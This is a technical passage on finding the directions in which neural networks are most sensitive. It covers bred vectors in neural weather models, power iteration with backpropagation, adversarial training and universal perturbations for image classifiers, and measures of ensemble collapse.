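Two groups applied breeding to neural weather models in the spring of 2024. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the fuller account in *Huge ensembles*, the published version of *Huge Ensembles Part I*. They used spherical Fourier neural operators (SFNOs), networks that process weather maps partly as waves on a sphere. Each network has 1.1 billion weights and takes in 74 weather variables on a quarter-degree grid, about 77 million numbers. It predicts the same variables six hours ahead.

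Twelve hours before the forecast starts, Mahesh and colleagues add random noise to one variable, the geopotential at 500 hectopascals. The noise is correlated over 500 km, so neighbouring grid points get similar values. Perturbing all 74 variables with separate noise could produce contradictions, such as more water vapour in the whole column of air but less in its lower layers. The 500-hectopascal field is also smooth, so smooth noise suits it better than it suits surface fields, which change abruptly at coasts and mountains. The first six-hour forecast spreads the perturbation to the other variables, and from then on the procedure perturbs all of them.

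After each step, they rescale the perturbation in each variable to 0.35 times the network's typical 48-hour forecast error for that variable. Because they use the network's own errors, they don't have to tune 74 amplitudes by hand. They chose the factor of 0.35 by testing forecasts for 2018, a year they kept out of the training data. They also clip the perturbed state so that humidity can't become negative.

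Each hemisphere has its own rescaling factor poleward of 20 degrees, with a gradual transition across the tropics, so that neither hemisphere dominates. After three steps, one forecast begins from the original state plus the bred vector, and another from the original state minus it.

Because these factors differ between variables and hemispheres, the rescaling changes the perturbation's direction as well as its amplitude. Breeding determines the spatial pattern within each variable, but the researchers choose how much each variable contributes. Even with a tiny amplitude and many rounds, the result would not in general be the leading Lyapunov vector.

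This can be a sensible compromise for building an ensemble. Toth and Kalnay went further and let the amplitude vary by region, with larger perturbations over poorly observed oceans, which improved forecasts for the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere. They considered their earlier hemispheric rescaling very good for studying a model's instabilities, but not necessarily the best for an ensemble. A single rescaling factor is easier to interpret when the goal is to find where a network is most sensitive.

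Three steps cover only 18 hours, whereas breeding took three or four days to settle in the US model, so these vectors probably keep more of their starting noise. They had still picked up structure that the noise lacked. In one example, the perturbation of near-surface air temperature was 0.56 K over land and 0.27 K over the ocean. That pattern is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the network responds to it as the atmosphere would.

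The third run starts at the forecast's starting time, and its output difference is added to that same starting state, whereas the standard algorithm would add it to the state six hours later.

The SFNO also needs inputs that it doesn't predict, including the height of the land and the angle of the sun. Mahesh and colleagues discovered after their analysis that they had supplied the wrong solar angle in the first two breeding steps. They repeated 52 forecasts with the error fixed and got nearly identical scores, partly because the last step had used the correct angle. This is reassuring about their results, but it also means that a mistake in the breeding code can go unnoticed if testers look only at forecast scores. A tester should also check that both runs receive the same additional inputs for the correct time.

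### What the bred vectors added to the spread

A good ensemble has a spread about equal to the typical error of its average forecast. Mahesh and colleagues trained 29 networks with different random starting weights and compared three ensembles on 52 start dates in 2018.

| Ensemble | Runs | Where the spread was too small |
|---|---|---|
| 29 networks, no bred vectors | 29 | Early in the forecast |
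| One network, 29 bred vectors, each added and subtracted | 58 | At 3 to 5 days |
| 29 networks, one bred vector each, added and subtracted | 58 | Early for most variables, with a ratio of spread to error near 1 later |

In a test of the combined ensemble on 732 forecasts from 2020, only the 500-hectopascal geopotential had enough spread at the start.

The 29 networks alone begin with too little spread because they all start from the same state. The ensemble therefore doesn't represent errors in that state. With bred vectors alone, the runs start from different states but share one network and its mistakes. If that network makes a region 1 K too warm, it does so in all 58 runs, which increases the error without increasing the spread.

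Mahesh and colleagues therefore attribute the shortfall at three to five days to missing model uncertainty. The shortfall isn't evidence that the 29 bred vectors had collapsed onto one direction. More bred vectors from the same network would not add the missing differences between networks.

Adding and subtracting each vector keeps the ensemble centred on the best estimate of the starting state, and it improved the average forecast on the 2018 data. Toth and Kalnay had tested giving each run its own bred vector and subtracting the average of all the perturbations, which also centred the ensemble. This produced less than two-thirds of the improvement they got from opposite pairs.

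Breeding took very little of the computing time. The SFNO takes about one second per six-hour step on a single NVIDIA A100 processor. For the larger ensemble in the second part of their work, Mahesh and colleagues made 128 bred vectors per network and used each twice, which gives 7,424 runs across the 29 networks. If the vectors share their control runs, breeding takes 387 steps per network, which adds 2.5% to the 15,360 steps for the 256 fifteen-day forecasts that follow.

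The choice of network also affected how far forecasts drifted apart. Before breeding any perturbations, Mahesh and colleagues compared SFNOs with 48 million, 218 million and 1.1 billion weights, starting each from nine consecutive weather states. The largest had the most realistic ratio of spread to error. It also reduces the resolution of its internal maps the least, and the researchers suspect that stronger reduction blurs small perturbations before they can grow. If so, a low gain may result from this blurring rather than from stable weather.

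### Six bred vectors and 90 networks

*Towards calibrated ensembles of neural weather model forecasts* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024), from the other 2024 group, also combined bred vectors with multiple versions of a network, but in different proportions. It used six bred vectors and 90 versions of AFNO, a predecessor of the SFNO, for a total of 540 runs. The 90 versions are copies of the weights saved at different points during training, which takes much less computation than training 90 networks from scratch. CW3E, the group's research centre in San Diego, reported in a 2025 notice, *Toward Calibrated Ensembles of Neural Weather Model Forecasts*, that producing all 540 five-day forecasts took five minutes on one graphics processor.

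Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) follow the original breeding algorithm more closely in *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution*. They add Gaussian noise to the weather state, run the network for six hours, subtract the control forecast and scale the difference back to the norm of the original noise. The vectors take about 8 to 12 rounds to settle, or two to three days of weather. For a study of the storm that damaged California's Oroville Dam spillway in February 2017, the group started breeding ten days before the forecast, which left ample time for the vectors to settle.

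The 540-run ensemble, which combined six bred vectors with 90 sets of weights, was competitive with ECMWF's 51-run ensemble in error and spread, and had better probabilistic skill over land for surface wind and air temperature. We can't tell from this comparison how much the bred vectors contributed relative to the weights.

### How bred vectors compare with plain noise

In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026, first released in November 2025), Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues isolated the effect of the perturbations. They ran 50-member ensembles of FuXi, GraphCast and an SFNO for August 2022, when Pakistan had catastrophic floods and southern China a record heatwave. Each network received four kinds of perturbation. Two were smooth random noise, either Gaussian or Perlin (a type from computer graphics). The other two were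 bred vectors, one made with a version of the method of Mahesh and colleagues and the other with a hemispheric variant following Baño-Medina and colleagues.

The hemispheric variant takes three six-hour rounds and rescales the difference between the perturbed forecast $f_p$ and the unperturbed forecast $f_u$ by

$$\Delta f=s\,\sigma_{\text{clim}}\,\frac{f_p-f_u}{h(f_p-f_u)}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{clim}}$ is the normal variability of each weather variable, $h$ measures the size of the difference separately in the north and the south, and $s$ sets the amplitude. The ensemble includes the final perturbation with both positive and negative signs.

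Plain noise did about as well as breeding, and perhaps slightly better. The choice of perturbation explained less than 10% of the variation in two general measures of forecast quality, while the choice of network explained most of it. Perturbations mattered more for the spread, explaining 30 to 50% of its variation for temperature, wind and rain one day into the forecast, but this share shrank over time. Almeida and colleagues conclude that when perturbations are smooth and have a suitable amplitude, their exact pattern matters less than their amplitude.

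This is a real objection to using breeding to improve ensemble forecasts, at least for these three networks, but a weaker one to using it to find sensitive directions. An ensemble needs the right amount of spread, and larger perturbations can produce it even along insensitive directions. Almeida and colleagues tuned the amplitude for each method and chose $s=0.35$ for Gaussian noise and $s=0.035$ for the hemispheric bred vectors, where $s$ multiplies the same normal variability in both cases. The comparison is rough because the two methods normalise their patterns differently, but the tenfold gap is what we would expect if bred perturbations grew considerably more than Gaussian ones. Measuring the gains of both at equal amplitude would show whether they do.

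### What breeding misses

Breeding can settle on a direction that isn't sensitive at all. Suppose we keep the input fixed, and the network's Jacobian there is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&10\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The starting perturbation (0, 1) has a gain of 10.01 in the first round. Over the next four rounds the gain falls to 1.50, 1.17, 1.07 and 1.03, and the perturbation settles on (1, 0), which has a gain of exactly 1. The leading singular vector is approximately (0.10, 0.995), with a gain of 10.06, so breeding has moved away from a direction about ten times as sensitive as the one it returns.

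The bred vector even grows much less than a random perturbation typically does, since the root-mean-square gain over all directions is about 7.1. This problem didn't arise in the toy network with the Jacobian diag(10, 9, 1), because a perturbation along any axis comes out along the same axis. Here, the second input mostly changes the first output. A perturbation along the second axis therefore grows tenfold once, but it then points along the first axis and can't grow that way again.

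The network maps the leading singular vector to (10.05, 0.50), which is within three degrees of the bred vector, (1, 0). The bred vector therefore points in nearly the same direction as the output of the most sensitive perturbation. If the control state changes from round to round, the bred vector depends on the Jacobians of past rounds and contains no information about the next one.

Toth and Kalnay didn't see this as a defect. A weather centre estimates the starting state of the atmosphere by running a short forecast from its previous estimate and correcting it with observations, which reduce the errors without removing them. This resembles a breeding cycle, so the errors that survive it should resemble bred vectors. In a simplified atmospheric model where the true state was known, Kalnay and colleagues report that a combination of ten bred vectors matched the short-forecast error to within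 an angle of 10 degrees in most areas.

On this view, a singular vector's rapid growth happens once, as the vector turns towards the leading Lyapunov vector, and only an unusual pattern of observation errors would trigger it. Toth and Kalnay add that perturbations that grow but don't resemble the actual errors can make an ensemble's average forecast worse.

The argument depends on where the errors come from. In the two-dimensional example, an error that has been through the network many times lies along (1, 0) and stays the same size. If every round also adds a fresh error of 0.01 to the second input, the next pass turns it into an error of 0.1 in the first. New observations bring in fresh errors, but Toth and Kalnay argue that with so many variables, a random error will overlap little with the few fastest-growing directions.

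That reply doesn't apply when someone chooses the perturbation deliberately, or when the input has no such history, as with a photograph. In those cases the tester needs the singular vectors. If the network's output can serve as an input, the tester can approximate these vectors from forward runs alone, using the Arnoldi method that Winkler and Denhard used on Pangu-Weather.

A simple precaution is to record the gain and the perturbation in every round, not only the last. In the example above, the gain in the first round was 10.01, almost the maximum. A gain that starts high and falls steadily suggests that breeding is moving the perturbation away from sensitive directions.

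### Which networks can be bred

Step 5 adds the output difference to the next input, which rules out image classifiers. Forecasting networks fit the algorithm best, although some need small adjustments. If a network standardises its inputs but returns physical units, the tester has to convert the difference before adding it. If a network predicts the change in the weather rather than the new weather, the tester has to add that change to the input before comparing the runs. FuXi and GraphCast take two successive weather maps as input and return one, so the tester perturbs both maps and forms the next pair from the later map and the new forecast.

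The method also suits recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The tester can perturb the hidden state in one copy of the network, feed the same items to both copies and rescale the difference between their hidden states. This finds directions in which the hidden state is sensitive, but it doesn't directly show which changes to the input text or sound would push the hidden state in those directions.

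The layers inside many networks are another candidate, since they often take and return lists of equal length. Breeding can then be run on a layer, but the result may mean little. Suppose a layer has the Jacobian diag(10, 1). Breeding at a fixed input finds the first direction, with a gain of 10. If we swap the layer's two outputs and change the next layer to match, the network computes the same function as before, and the layer's singular values are still 10 and 1. But breeding from (1, 1) now gives (1, 10), then (10, 10), which is (1, 1) again after rescaling, so it alternates between these two directions forever.

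The bred vector of a single layer thus depends on how the outputs happen to be numbered. Breeding makes more sense when each output position has the same meaning as the corresponding input position, as in a forecasting model. This correspondence is more plausible for layers that add a correction to their input than for layers that replace it.

The only published uses of breeding on neural networks seem to be in weather models, so its value for recurrent networks and inner layers is still theoretical.

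## Power iteration with backpropagation

Power iteration alternates a forward pass with backpropagation, which carries a pattern of output changes back to the inputs. It works on any differentiable network, including image classifiers and others that breeding can't search. It converges to the leading singular vector, which breeding can miss.

### The update

For a unit vector $v$, the squared gain under the Jacobian is $\|Jv\|^2=v^TJ^TJv$. Its gradient with respect to $v$ is $2J^TJv$, so $J^TJv$ points in the direction in which the squared gain rises fastest. Power iteration replaces $v$ with this vector and rescales it:

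$$v\leftarrow\frac{J^TJv}{\|J^TJv\|}$$

At a fixed input $x$, the steps are:

1. Start from a random unit vector $v$.
2. Compute $y=Jv$ with a forward derivative pass, which pushes $v$ through the network layer by layer and multiplies it by each layer's derivative. The length of $y$ is the current gain.
3. Compute $z=J^Ty$ with a backward pass. To do this, hold $y$ fixed, form the single number $y^Tf(x)$ and backpropagate. The gradient of that number with respect to $x$ is $J^Ty$.
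4. Set $v=z/\|z\|$ and go back to step 2.

Neither pass stores the Jacobian, which can take a lot of memory even for modest networks. Khrulkov and Oseledets calculate that storing the Jacobians of one early layer of the image classifier VGG-19 for 64 images would take roughly 30 terabytes.

Weather researchers call the two passes the tangent linear model and the adjoint model. Someone has to write and maintain both for a physics-based model, but standard software supplies them for a neural network. *Implementation of tangent linear and adjoint models for neural networks* (2026) builds the adjoint with the same trick as in step 3. An easy mistake in that step is to forget to hold $y$ fixed, in which case the software also differentiates $y$ and returns something other than $J^Ty$. A quick test is to draw random vectors $u$ and $v$ and check that $u^T(Jv)$ equals $(J^Tu)^Tv$ up to rounding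 error.

Some software lacks a forward derivative pass for computing $Jv$. *JIVE* (2026), a method for making a generative model's samples more varied, approximates $Jv$ by running the network with and without a small perturbation along $v$ and dividing the difference in outputs by the perturbation's amplitude. Khrulkov and Oseledets instead use backpropagation twice, first to compute $J^Tu$ and then to differentiate $(J^Tu)^Tv$ with respect to $u$. Because $J^Tu$ is linear in $u$, this gradient is exactly $Jv$.

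The same scheme works with other ways of measuring length. If the squared lengths of the input and output perturbations are $v^TE_0v$ and $y^TE_1y$, as with an energy norm, the update becomes $v\leftarrow E_0^{-1}J^TE_1Jv$, followed by rescaling. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) similarly inserts a matrix between the two passes to study the internal activations of language models. This matrix turns changes in the scores of the possible next tokens into changes in their probabilities, so adding 1 to every score counts as no change. This removes the problem with raw scores described earlier.

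### How fast it converges

We can write any starting vector as a sum of the singular vectors, $v=c_1v_1+c_2v_2+\dots$. Each round multiplies $c_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$ and then rescales everything, so after $k$ rounds

$$\frac{c_i^{(k)}}{c_1^{(k)}}=\frac{c_i}{c_1}\left(\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right)^{2k}$$

The second component fades most slowly, by a factor of $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$ per round.

In the toy network with Jacobian diag(10, 9, 1), one round does the work of two forward passes. A start at (1, 1, 1) becomes (100, 81, 1), or (0.78, 0.63, 0.01) after rescaling to unit length. The second component takes many more rounds to fade:

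| Rounds | Second component relative to first, breeding | Second component relative to first, power iteration | Gain, power iteration | Angle to leading singular vector, power iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 9.62 | 39° |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 9.90 | 19° |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 9.99 | 7° |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.015 | 10.00 | 0.8° |

In power iteration, the gain never falls from one round to the next except through rounding error, so a larger drop points to a bug. Breeding has no such guarantee. In the two-dimensional example where breeding moved away from the sensitive direction, one round of power iteration starting from breeding's final answer gives almost exactly the leading singular vector.

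*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026), which studies networks that apply the same computation repeatedly, uses 10 rounds and a convergence tolerance of $10^{-3}$. These settings are more than enough if the largest singular value is much larger than the second, but in the toy network the direction would still be 7 degrees off. If the two largest singular values are equal, the search converges to a mixture of their directions that depends on the starting direction.

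To limit rounding error, the same paper runs the calculation in Float32, switches off TF32 (a faster but less precise way of multiplying Float32 numbers on NVIDIA chips), and replaces the optimised attention routines with a plain version.

### Cost and access compared with breeding

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) applies power iteration to changes in a network's weights. It counts about two forward passes per round for $Jv$, plus one forward and one backward pass for the transpose. If the input is fixed, a tester can keep the control run and its stored activations, so each further round needs only one perturbed forward run and one backward pass.

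A backward pass to the inputs takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so one round of power iteration takes about as much computation as two rounds of breeding. In the toy network, both shrink the second component by the same factor, 0.81. Power iteration is therefore not much faster where breeding works well. Unlike breeding, however, it finds the leading singular vector even if the network turns perturbations into different patterns, and it works with any output format.

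The price is the extra memory, and the access to weights and code, that breeding does without.

Having the code isn't always enough for backpropagation, because developers sometimes block gradients to save memory during training. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* describes removing such blocks from a network's repeated step and checking that the outputs stayed the same. With the blocks in place, backpropagation would have returned the derivatives of only part of the computation, without any error message.

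### Why one gradient step is not enough

One backward pass finds the most sensitive direction if the output is a single number. For a list of numbers, the result depends on the pattern of output changes that the backward pass starts from. A backward pass from $u_1=Jv_1/\sigma_1$, the pattern that the most sensitive perturbation $v_1$ produces in the output, would return the direction $v_1$, but the tester doesn't know $u_1$ before finding $v_1$.

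With cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, the pattern sent backward is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the right class and 0 for the others). Suppose the three outputs of the toy network are class scores, class 2 is correct, class 3 is almost as likely, and class 1 has a negligible probability. The pattern is then proportional to (0, −1, 1), and the backward pass turns it into (0, −9, 1). This perturbation has a gain of 8.95 and no component along the first axis, where the gain is 10. It is the right perturbation for a tester who cares only about the margin between classes 2 and 3, but not for one who wants the largest change in the scores.

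A tester could instead take one gradient step on the squared change in the output, $\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|^2$. Its gradient is zero at $\delta=0$, so the step has to start from a random perturbation, and it then amounts to one round of power iteration. For the 150,000-input network considered earlier, whose leading direction has twice the gain of every other, one round raises the leading component from 1/387 to about 1/97 of the rest. The leading component takes five rounds to become larger than the rest.

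A single round can still be useful when the leading direction itself isn't needed. *JIVE*, which aims for variety, uses one round to bias random perturbations towards the sensitive directions. This takes little compute, and the paper reports that it works more reliably than a forward pass alone.

### Larger perturbations: projected gradient ascent

Power iteration uses the Jacobian at $x$, so it describes perturbations small enough for the response to be linear. To find the most damaging perturbation of a given larger size $\varepsilon$, testers use projected gradient ascent. It starts from a random perturbation and repeats the step

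$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi\left(\delta+\alpha\,J(x+\delta)^T\left[f(x+\delta)-f(x)\right]\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ shrinks the perturbation back to length $\varepsilon$ if it has become longer. This version climbs the squared change in the output. It measures that change with real runs of the network and recomputes the Jacobian at the perturbed input in every round.

If $\varepsilon$ is small, the difference in brackets is $J\delta$ and the Jacobian barely changes, so the vector inside $\Pi$ becomes

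$$\delta+\alpha J^TJ\delta=(I+\alpha J^TJ)\,\delta$$

Each round multiplies the component along $v_i$ by $1+\alpha\sigma_i^2$. As $\alpha$ grows, the 1 becomes negligible and the method approaches power iteration. A small step reaches the same final direction more slowly. In the toy network with $\alpha=0.01$, the factors are 2, 1.81 and 1.01, so each round multiplies the size of the second component relative to the first by 0.905, compared with 0.81 for power iteration. The method therefore needs about 21 rounds to reduce the second component as much as power iteration does in 10.

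For larger perturbations, the search can stop at a local maximum, so it is worth repeating from several random starts. Opposite perturbations may also have different effects, so the tester should try both signs. The typhoon search by Pu and colleagues was a finite-amplitude search of this kind, with 200 gradient-based rounds and two perturbation sizes.

### The link with adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a network more robust by searching for a damaging perturbation of each training example and training the network on the perturbed examples. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proves that, under certain conditions, adversarial training is the same as penalizing the network's largest gain at each training example.

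Their proof concerns networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, such a network is exactly linear. The theorem requires that:

- every allowed perturbation leaves all the units in the same state,
- the step size of the projected gradient ascent tends to infinity,
- the search maximises the length of the change in the class scores,
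- the norms for the input and the output are each the Euclidean norm, the maximum norm or the sum of absolute values.

Under these conditions $f(x+\delta)-f(x)$ equals $J\delta$, so the worst change over all perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon$ times the largest gain, and penalising one is the same as penalising the other. Both methods also use the same update to look for the worst perturbation, but they may not find it. With the maximum norm on the input and the Euclidean norm on the output, computing the largest gain is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always succeeds.

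The experiments went beyond these conditions. Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, and attacked it with ten rounds of projected gradient ascent on the cross-entropy loss. For 200 test images, they computed the singular vectors of the Jacobian up to the layer before the class scores and measured their overlap with the attack perturbations. The overlap was strong for the leading singular vectors and weaker for lower-ranked ones. They found no alignment in an untrained network with random weights. The paper shows the alignment only as curves and doesn't summarize it in a single number.

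This is good evidence that practical attacks exploit the directions with the largest gain, but the theorem doesn't fully explain why. With a cross-entropy loss, the output pattern in each round comes from the predicted probabilities, not from $J\delta$, so the attack isn't power iteration even on an exactly linear network. One possible explanation is that training makes a classifier most sensitive along the directions that separate its classes, so both searches find those directions.

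The alignment also weakened as the perturbations grew. For an ordinary network, the linear approximation got worse with distance from the original image, and the largest singular value rose near the test images. Power iteration there can therefore underestimate the effect of a larger perturbation. Networks trained adversarially, or with the gain penalty, stayed nearly linear up to the perturbation size used in training. Roth and colleagues expect it would be hard to extend the proof to perturbations that switch units on or off, because the effect of each switch depends on the weights and input.

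The two training methods gave similar protection against attacks. Before comparing them, Roth and colleagues tuned the penalty so that both networks had about the same accuracy on unperturbed images (84.6% with the penalty and 83.6% with adversarial training, compared with 93.5% for ordinary training). An older penalty, which bounds the gain by multiplying each layer's largest singular value, gave hardly any protection. That bound applies to every possible input, so it can be far above the gain at real images.

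They also varied the step size in adversarial training. Robustness rose with step size and then levelled off, even at very large values, as the link with power iteration would suggest.

### One perturbation for many images

A singular vector of the Jacobian is specific to the input at which the Jacobian is computed. In 2017, Khrulkov and Oseledets looked for a single perturbation that would mislead a classifier on most photographs. They stacked the Jacobians of a batch of images into one tall matrix and applied power iteration to it. Each iteration runs the forward and backward passes for every image and sums the results.

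They also needed other norms, because they wanted to limit the change in every pixel. Their generalised power method, based on work by Boyd from 1974, measures the input in the $p$-norm and the output in the $q$-norm, where the $q$-norm is the $q$-th root of the sum of the $q$-th powers of the absolute values. The update is

$$v\leftarrow\psi_{p'}\left(J^T\psi_q(Jv)\right),\qquad \psi_r(y)=\operatorname{sign}(y)\,|y|^{r-1}$$

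followed by rescaling, with $1/p+1/p'=1$ and $\psi$ applied to each number separately. With $p=q=2$ this is ordinary power iteration. Khrulkov and Oseledets used the maximum norm for the input, for which $p'=1$ and $\psi_{p'}$ keeps only the sign of each entry. For the output they used $q=10$, which raises each output change to the ninth power and so concentrates the search on the largest ones.

They used hidden layers as the output instead of the final scores, assuming that a large disturbance early in the network would carry through to the label. They computed each perturbation from the same 64 images and scaled it to 10 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a change that is hard to see. They then added each perturbation to every photograph in the collection the 64 images came from (50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes) and counted how often the predicted label changed.

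| Network | Layer | Leading singular value | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | block2_pool | 1,166 | 52% |
| VGG-16 | block3_conv3 | 6,283 | 50% |
| VGG-19 | block2_pool | 785 | 60% |
| VGG-19 | block3_conv1 | 1,275 | 33% |
| ResNet50 | conv1 | 60 | 44% |
| ResNet50 | bn5a_branch2c | 139 | 34% |

Within each network, the layer with the larger singular value in this table gave the weaker attack. This can happen because a layer's singular value depends on how its outputs are scaled. If we multiply a layer's outputs by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but the layer's singular value is ten times as large. The singular values of different hidden layers are therefore not comparable, and a tester should judge a perturbation by its effect on the final output.

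The method needed little data. With 16 images instead of 64, the perturbation for VGG-19 still changed 56% of the labels, and setting $q=5$ raised the rate to roughly 63%. Khrulkov and Oseledets estimated that 30 rounds on 32 images would take about a minute on one graphics processor of the time. An earlier method by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took about ten minutes on 128 images and changed roughly 20% of the labels. It needed about 3,000 images to change about 60%.

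The perturbations also carried over to other networks. The one made for VGG-19 changed 60% of VGG-16's labels and 47% of ResNet50's, more than the perturbations made for those networks did. It consists largely of edge-like patterns. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that false edges disrupt all three networks because they all detect edges in their early layers.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applies the Euclidean counterpart of this batch method to a particle physics network. It averages $J^TJ$ over 8,000 events and takes the eigenvectors of the average. The inputs here are 256 internal activations, so the averaged matrix is small enough to store and the study doesn't need power iteration. A few events with large Jacobians could dominate such an average. The study keeps a direction only if it appears again in a separate set of events, a precaution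 that would suit any search over a batch.

### Singular vectors of neural weather models

In 2020, Scher and Messori computed the singular vectors of a neural weather model more directly than by power iteration. Their network forecasts one quantity at roughly 5,000 grid points, so they could compute the whole Jacobian and pass it to a standard numerical routine. Computing the Jacobian takes one gradient computation per output, so they limited the work by starting forecasts only every second day. They note that the Lanczos algorithm would be faster. It uses the same forward and backward products as power iteration but combines the results of all rounds instead of keeping only the last.

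The two researchers mixed the leading singular vectors with random weights to make 100 perturbed forecasts, and compared these with three other ensembles. One added independent random noise at every grid point, another switched off random parts of the network, and the last consisted of 20 retrained copies. All four were more accurate than the single unperturbed forecast. Retraining gave the lowest error. Random noise did about as well as the singular vectors, which surprised the researchers.

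The best amplitudes suggest why. The noise that gave the lowest average error had a standard deviation of 0.03 at each grid point, for a total length of about 2.2. The best singular-vector perturbations combined 40 vectors with weights of about 0.3, for a length of about 1.9. The two ensembles had similar spread after 60 hours, so the noise must have grown about as much as the singular vectors. For the best score on the whole probability forecast, the noise was about three times as long as the singular-vector perturbation. These comparisons are rough because the tested amplitudes were about a factor of three apart, but they don't suggest that the network has a few extremely sensitive directions.

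Scher and Messori also found that their network's errors don't grow exponentially, unlike errors in the real atmosphere, which do at first. They took this as a warning that the network doesn't represent the underlying dynamics and that their result may not apply to better models.

A better model gave a different result. Gramlich (2025), in *Singular vectors in machine learning-based weather prediction models*, a master's thesis from Karlsruhe, used Pangu-Weather to make daily 50-member forecasts for Europe for all of 2022. The singular-vector ensemble beat one made with Gaussian noise for all five weather variables and at all forecast lengths compared, and its lead grew with forecast length. But it usually did slightly worse, by up to 5%, than an ensemble perturbed with scaled patterns from randomly chosen past weather. Those patterns resemble real weather, unlike independent noise at each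 grid point, so realistic structure may matter at least as much as maximum growth for an ensemble.

Gramlich's thesis follows the Arnoldi method of Winkler and Denhard instead of using backpropagation. The method repeatedly runs the forecast model to build a small set of perpendicular perturbations, then looks for the combinations of them that the model amplifies most. Gramlich built 35 such perturbations for each forecast and kept 25 singular vectors. These vectors tilted westward with height at the start and grew into larger patterns, as those of physics-based models do.

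The white noise that started each search was still visible in the vectors at wavelengths below about 100 km, and Gramlich suggests that a larger set of perturbations might reduce it. With so few perturbations for a model with tens of millions of inputs, the search may also miss the most sensitive direction. Apart from the starting noise, the search builds its perturbations from the model's outputs, so an input pattern that the model never produces can enter only through that noise. In the linear range, the gains the search finds are lower bounds on the leading singular value. Running power iteration with backpropagation on the same forecasts would measure the gap.

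## When separate searches converge on one direction

Searches that start from different random noise usually all return the same direction, up to sign, after enough rounds. This agreement is reassuring if the tester only wants the leading singular vector. But a tester who wants an ensemble of several sensitive directions gets copies of one perturbation, which test only a single direction and distort any estimate of the network's overall sensitivity.

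### Why the starting noise stops mattering

Two power-iteration searches at the same input start from different mixtures of the singular vectors, but each round scales the components by the same factors in both searches. The second component shrinks relative to the first by a factor of $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$ per round, so both searches converge to $v_1$ or $-v_1$. The starting noise affects only the sign and how long convergence takes. A search that started with no $v_1$ component would be an exception, but random noise almost always has one.

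Breeding works the same way, but because the control state changes, bred vectors converge to the leading Lyapunov vector instead of $v_1$. The speed of convergence depends on the gap between the two fastest long-term growth rates. If the leading perturbation grows by a factor of 1.5 per day and the next by 1.4, the difference between two bred vectors shrinks by about 7% a day. Finding the second and later Lyapunov vectors requires removing the earlier ones after every step because, as Kalnay and colleagues point out, all of them would otherwise converge to the first.

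In a large network, collapse can start late and then happen quickly. The network in the earlier example has 150,000 inputs, and its leading direction has twice the gain of every other. Two random perturbations start out almost perpendicular, so the cosine between them (the dot product of their unit vectors) is close to 0. If the leading component doubles relative to the rest in each round, the cosine's absolute value is still only about 0.10 after seven rounds, but it reaches 0.64 after nine and 0.99 after twelve. A tester who stopped at seven rounds would find two directions that look independent but are still mostly starting noise.

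### Ensemble dimension

With two perturbations, one cosine describes how similar they are. With $k$ perturbations there are many cosines, and the ensemble dimension condenses them into one number. The tester puts the cosine between members $i$ and $j$ in row $i$ and column $j$ of a $k\times k$ matrix, computes its eigenvalues $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$, and takes

$$D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\sqrt{\mu_i}\right)^2}{\sum_i\mu_i}$$

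The matrix has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to $k$. If all members are perpendicular, every eigenvalue is 1 and $D=k^2/k=k$. If all lie along one line, one eigenvalue is $k$, the others are 0, and $D=k^2/k^2=1$. Reversing the sign of a member doesn't change the eigenvalues, so $D$ counts a perturbation and its opposite as one direction. An ensemble of 50 runs made from 25 vectors, each added and subtracted, therefore has a dimension of at most 25.

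For two members with cosine $c$, the matrix has ones on the diagonal and $c$ in the other two places. Its eigenvalues are $1+c$ and $1-c$, which gives

$$D=\frac{\left(\sqrt{1+c}+\sqrt{1-c}\right)^2}{2}=1+\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

The square root is the length of one unit vector's component perpendicular to the other, so $D-1$ measures how much the second member adds to the first.

This number falls in the toy network with Jacobian diag(10, 9, 1), applied once per cycle. One run starts from (1, 1, 1) and the other from (1, −1, 1). After $k$ cycles, the ratio of the second component to the first is $0.9^k$ in one run and $-0.9^k$ in the other.

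| Cycles | Cosine between the runs | Ensemble dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 1.62 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 1.24 |
| 40 | 0.9996 | 1.03 |

The dimension rises slightly in the first cycle because the two runs shared their third component, which the network almost removes. It then falls. Power iteration applies the gains twice per round, so it lowers the dimension to 1.24 after 10 rounds and 1.03 after 20.

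For larger ensembles, Kalnay and colleagues give the rule of thumb that the dimension is about 2 if half the members point in one direction and half in another. If nine of ten members point in the same direction and the tenth is perpendicular to them, the formula gives 1.6.

The dimension also depends on the size of the ensemble. If every pair of members has a cosine of 0.99, or an angle of about 8 degrees, the dimension is 1.14 for two members, 1.64 for ten and 2.02 for twenty. It grows because the formula takes square roots, which increase the combined contribution of many small leftover components. It is therefore safest to compare dimensions only between ensembles of the same size, and to look at the cosines as well.

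### Collapse in a toy atmosphere

The best measurements of collapse come from Lorenz-96, a set of equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz devised as a caricature of the atmosphere. It has $K$ sites in a ring, like weather stations around a circle of latitude, and the value $X_k$ at each site changes according to

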